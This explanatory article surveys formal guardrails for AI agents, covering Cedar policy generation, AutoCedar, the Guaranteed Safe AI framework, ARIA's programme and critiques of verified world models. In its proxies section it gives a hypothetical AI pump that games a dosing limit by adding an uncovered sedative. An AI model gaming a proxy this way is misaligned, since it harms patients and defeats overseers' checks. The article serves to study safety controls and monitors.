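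Some of the generated rules were mistranslated, making them too strict or too lenient. For the requirement "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 generated a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rule against heating unsuitable objects did not cover a kettle filled with wine.

### Coverage of a medical policy

Hong and colleagues had created an 88-rule medical policy for MedAgentBench and written code for 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues applied their method to the whole policy, giving it to Gemini 3 Pro along with the agent's instructions and descriptions of its tools. Cedar's software checked the result for mechanical faults, and another language model judged whether it matched the written policy.

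They report that the Cedar rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-written checks, citing the share of recorded episodes that the rules would block. On ordinary tasks where the checks had already reduced violations of their own rules to zero, the Cedar rules would still have blocked 55.7% of episodes.

That figure is hard to interpret as coverage. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary episodes in which the agent tried to change a record, but a useless policy that banned every change would have blocked all 86. The researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete with the rules in place. Some of the blocks came from rules that a language model had copied from Hong and colleagues' code, not from the written policy.

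The comparison may also be unfair to the Cedar rules because it uses recorded runs, in which the agent can't respond to a denial. The two rules that applied most often require the agent to restate which patient it means and to get confirmation before a change. A live agent could do both after a denial and try again.

Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. A rule such as "look up the patient's allergies before prescribing" therefore works only if other software supplies the history. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of actions to future work, while LeanGuard's operators can express them directly.

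### Approving the meaning in small parts

AutoCedar is designed for access rules in general, not just for agents. In its main example, a musician shares an unreleased album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo.

A language model proposes a short condition for each sentence, and a reviewer approves or rejects it. From the approved conditions, the program calculates a floor, which contains the requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling, which contains all the requests it may allow. The finished policy has to satisfy:

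floor ⊆ permitted requests ⊆ ceiling

The sign ⊆ means that everything in one set is also in the next. If the document states that its list of permissions is complete, the floor and the ceiling are the same. An SMT solver then compares the policy with both limits for every possible request. If the policy omits the embargo rule, the solver returns a specific request that exceeds the ceiling, in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. The language model uses this example to correct the policy but can't change the limits.

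The reviewer's decisions matter because the solver can't check them. For example, "Band members may download any track" could become a test of whether the user has the role "band member". Members of every other band on the site could then download the album, and no later check would detect the error.

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements with known correct policies. It produced an equivalent policy for 178 of them, while the same language model did so for 132 when it wrote the policies directly. AutoCedar failed to finish in three cases. The other 19 policies were wrong but passed the solver's checks, and every error came from the floors and ceilings.

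In 17 of these 19 cases, the floor included requests that should be denied, so the solver made sure that the policy allowed them. The requirements were also more explicit than real documents tend to be, because a language model had written them from structured specifications. The researchers have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers, so it is unclear how many of the 17 errors a person would have caught.

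## Proposals to specify harm itself

Rules about refunds and downloads name actions that somebody has already judged wrong. But nobody can list every harmful action in advance for a system that treats patients or runs a power grid. Some researchers therefore want to specify the harm itself and have a program work out which actions would cause it.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches. They argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance about powerful AI. Their design has three parts:

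- The world model predicts what each action would do. For every situation and action, it gives one or more probability distributions over what happens next.
- The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an AI system in a given world model, such as the probability of an accident.
- The verifier calculates this number or a limit on it.

With π for the AI system's way of choosing actions, m for the world model and ψ for the specification, a guarantee might be:

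ψ(π, m) ≤ 0.0001

If ψ is the probability of an overdose, the formula means that an overdose happens at most once in 10,000 treatments in the world model. This verifier needs predictions because the specification is about consequences, whereas a monitor like LeanGuard can apply its rules without predicting anything. The AI system can remain a black box as long as the verifier can show that the system's outputs are acceptable.

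### A dosing limit

Suppose an AI system controls a hospital painkiller pump, and the rule is "never give more than 4 mg in an hour" (the figures are invented). The world model only has to cover the pump. If the pump delivers between 95% and 105% of the amount ordered, the model can allow every value in that range without assigning probabilities. The verifier can then prove that a program ordering at most 3.8 mg an hour stays within the limit, because 3.8 × 1.05 = 3.99.

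"In an hour" still has to become a predicate. If the programmer counts by the clock, the pump may give 3.8 mg at 10:59 and another 3.8 mg at 11:01. A limit on every period of 60 minutes prevents this:

Dose(t − 60, t) ≤ 4 for every minute t

An engineer can settle such questions, and the pump can measure everything in the formula.

### A definition of harm

The rule "do the patient no serious harm" requires much more.

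| | Dosing limit | No serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The pump's accuracy and the drug's concentration | Also the patient's body, her other medicines and how staff respond to alarms |
| Specification | The amount delivered in any 60 minutes | A definition of serious harm and an acceptable probability of it |
| Verifier | A proof for every sequence of orders | Probably a limit on the probability of harm |

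Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm in terms of cause and effect. Each outcome in the world model has a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a default utility represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if two conditions hold:

1. It leads to an outcome with a utility below the default.
2. A different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose the pump gives a patient 6 mg and she has to stay in hospital for an extra day, an outcome with a utility of 0.6. If it had given her 4 mg, she would have gone home on time, with a utility of 0.9. The pump harmed her if the default is 0.8, but not if the hospital sets the default at 0.5 because patients like her often do worse.

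To apply the definition, someone has to supply the utilities, the default and the list of alternative actions. "Harm" is a vague word, so disputes about borderline cases become disputes about these inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### Levels of specification

They also rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The examples in the table are not theirs.

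| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 1 | Human judges follow their intuitions | People rating a chatbot's answers |
| 2 | A black-box AI system interprets rules in natural language | gpt-oss-safeguard applying a moderation policy |
| 3 | People write formal rules for limited properties | The dosing limit |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks supplying some concepts | "No person gets an animal label", with a network that detects people |
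| 5 | AI writes the parts and people audit them all | AutoCedar, if a person reviews every condition |
| 6 | People write formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full definition of serious harm |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want | – |

Level 4 has the advantage that a network can learn concepts that nobody can define, but the proof then depends on the network's grounding, just as the photo tagger's rule depends on its person detector.

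The other two parts have similar scales. World models range from no model at all, through learned simulators and models that experts have audited, to models with a proven link to the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read. A high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on another, since even a flawless proof about an inaccurate simulator doesn't establish that the system is safe in the real world.

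### The ARIA programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, supports this work through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple first directed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

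In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had dropped its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. The new director, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she explains that £18 million moved from machine learning to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write and check models, specifications and proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

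ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, though the first-round projects continue. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. New funding goes mainly to cybersecurity, for teams that build verified components and teams that try to break them.

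Cybersecurity largely avoids having to define harm. Designers don't need to predict who would get hurt to specify which messages a firewall should let through. But Ammann's plan also includes specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Using doing nothing as the baseline can give a different result from using a default utility. If the patient in the example would have had a utility of 0.4 without any painkiller, the 6 mg dose left her better off, so it wouldn't count as harm.

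### Does harm lie outside every formal model?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no specification can capture harm completely. Let O be the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and S the specification. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about whether a case is harmful, and the mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of it the specification removes. The theorem is:

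I(O; S) < H(O)

By definition, I(O; S) equals H(O) − H(O|S), where H(O|S) is the uncertainty about O that remains once the specification is known. The theorem therefore amounts only to the claim that some uncertainty remains. Young's proof starts from the premise that harm, being external to the specification, contains information the specification lacks. That premise is the same claim in words, so the proof assumes its conclusion.

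The premise is also false in general. A coin toss happens outside a notebook, but a notebook that correctly records the outcome contains all the information about it. Young also argues that people's disagreement about what "harm" means gives it positive entropy and so leaves a gap, but a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and the notebook still leaves nothing out. Young compares this result to the halting problem, but the proof that the halting problem is undecidable doesn't assume its conclusion.

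Even a true version of the theorem would not rule out a safety guarantee. Suppose 20 of 100 equally likely actions are harmful, and a specification blocks 40, including all 20 harmful ones. H(O) is about 0.72 bits and I(O; S) about 0.32, so the specification captures less than half of the information about harm, yet it lets no harmful action through. Young proposes the ratio of I(O; S) to H(O) as a measure of safety, but a specification that permitted every harmful action and blocked all the others would score a perfect 1.

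Young's medical example makes a better argument than the theorem. A triage system has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Some people want to minimise total harm, while others want to protect whoever is worst off, and no measurement will show who is right. A hospital can write one answer into the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society deliberate about such choices. The system could then be proved to follow the hospital's choice, but people who reject that choice would still say it causes harm.

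### Can anyone validate the world model?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that mathematicians can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could show that bugs would not make the program fail, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for only around 20% of the risk.

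Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating a human body for years. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls this kind of modelling "wildly past the state of the art". In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

A reader of Dickson's essay called its objection a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is a much narrower task, since a machine could compare each order with a list. But in the same paper they also imagine an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies to that example.

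In her essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann argues that a model can be accurate without being exact, as long as it covers everything that could really happen. The pump model does this because it gives only a range for the flow. It also doesn't require complete data about the pump's initial state.

This is useful only if the range is narrow enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, as a set of possible behaviours for which the verifier must establish safety. Suppose a chatbot is about to tell a traveller that his flight was cancelled. If the model includes every possible reaction, such as driving recklessly to another airport, the verifier will block the message and probably every other message, but if the model leaves that reaction out, the guarantee doesn't cover it. A critic commenting on Ammann's essay asks how anyone would construct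 such a model of human psychology, and nobody seems to have a convincing answer yet.

One can also include the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a short period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, and past data may be a poor guide because powerful AI is likely to create situations nobody has seen before.

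A monitor can help by comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to a simpler backup system when they differ. Another comment on the essay calls monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed there was a guarantee. This objection seems mistaken, since the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. But monitoring helps only if the first sign of trouble comes before the damage, as when a hospital notices a pump running slightly fast and stops it. It doesn't help if the first sign is that a virus has already escaped from a laboratory.

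Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because outsiders can then challenge the assumptions, though stating them doesn't make them more likely to be true.

### Who checks the specification?

A proof also does not show that the specification is right. Ammann accepts this in her plan for ARIA, writing that as verification expands, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the toolkit is therefore meant to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

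The usual reply is that people can review a short formula more easily than a large neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, where the rules are much simpler than a program that plays well. McIlraith expects people to talk to computers mostly in natural language, but she wants formal languages for safety-critical systems, where precision matters. When developers train a robot by trial and error, they usually express its goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. In practice, she says, a graduate student writes a long Python program to produce those numbers. Her group instead writes the reward as an automaton, a short formal rule that is easier to check.

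But a formula can be short because its predicates leave the difficult parts to be specified elsewhere. "Never cause SeriousHarm(patient)" is shorter than the dosing limit, and a reviewer can approve it in seconds without learning what the system will do. To review it properly, she would have to examine the utilities, the default and the model of the patient's body.

Reviewers also get tired and careless. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) argues that when programmers use AI to write code, the person who must repeatedly approve specifications and resolve ambiguities becomes the least reliable part of the process, because many programmers accept every change by default. One of its examples is Astrogator, which has users confirm their request in a formal language designed to be readable. In a test on 1,260 programs, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect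 code in 92%. These figures measure how well Astrogator compares code with a request, not how well users notice that a request is wrong.

### Proxies and partial specifications

Developers can also replace harm with a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the dosing limit. Doctors care about milligrams only because too many are dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in normal situations and fail when an AI system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the pump's developers reward low pain scores, the AI system might keep the painkiller within the 4 mg limit but add a sedative that the limit doesn't cover.

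A conservative proxy is meant to permit only safe actions, even if it also forbids many safe ones. The hospital could allow only listed drugs, at listed doses, for patients whose records show no allergy or conflicting medicine, and have the system call a nurse in every other case. This doesn't require a general definition of harm. But refusing to act can also do harm, as when a patient in severe pain has to wait for a busy nurse. Conservative proxies therefore work best where doing nothing is safe. They suit a DNA synthesizer better than a self-driving car, which can't safely switch off in traffic.

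A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Defining what counts as correctly recognizing a pedestrian in every possible image is hard, but "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly clear. Proving that the car meets this specification is still difficult, because the proof has to cover everything the cameras might miss.

Partial specifications have the best record so far. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Dalrymple and colleagues list further possibilities, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in permitted places. Critics largely agree that verifying software is useful. Dickson expects verified code to be valuable for power plants and water treatment. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports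 such work but denies that it can replace other AI safety research.

### What "guarantee" means

Some of the dispute is about what "guarantee" means. Dickson writes that advocates mostly expect proofs of a 0% failure rate for complex systems in the physical world, and he regards anything weaker as an estimate. In a comment, Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues use "guarantee" for proofs and for firm limits on a probability, but also for estimates that become reliable only with more computing time. Most engineers would probably not call such estimates guarantees.

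Other disagreements are empirical. Researchers can find out whether a model of a virus or a crowd is accurate enough to be useful, how often reviewers miss a faulty specification, and how much AI helps. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would get better at proving theorems, but doubted that it would help enough with modelling and specification. The rapid progress that led ARIA to change course doesn't settle this, because stronger general abilities don't show that anyone can validate a model of human behaviour. The triage dispute is different, because even with better models a hospital would still have to decide whose injuries should count for more.

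Both sides could accept a guarantee that states its conditions, such as "The pump gives at most 4 mg in any hour if it is accurate to within 5% and the bag contains the labelled concentration." This statement would still be true if a nurse attached a double-strength bag and the patient got 7.98 mg in an hour.
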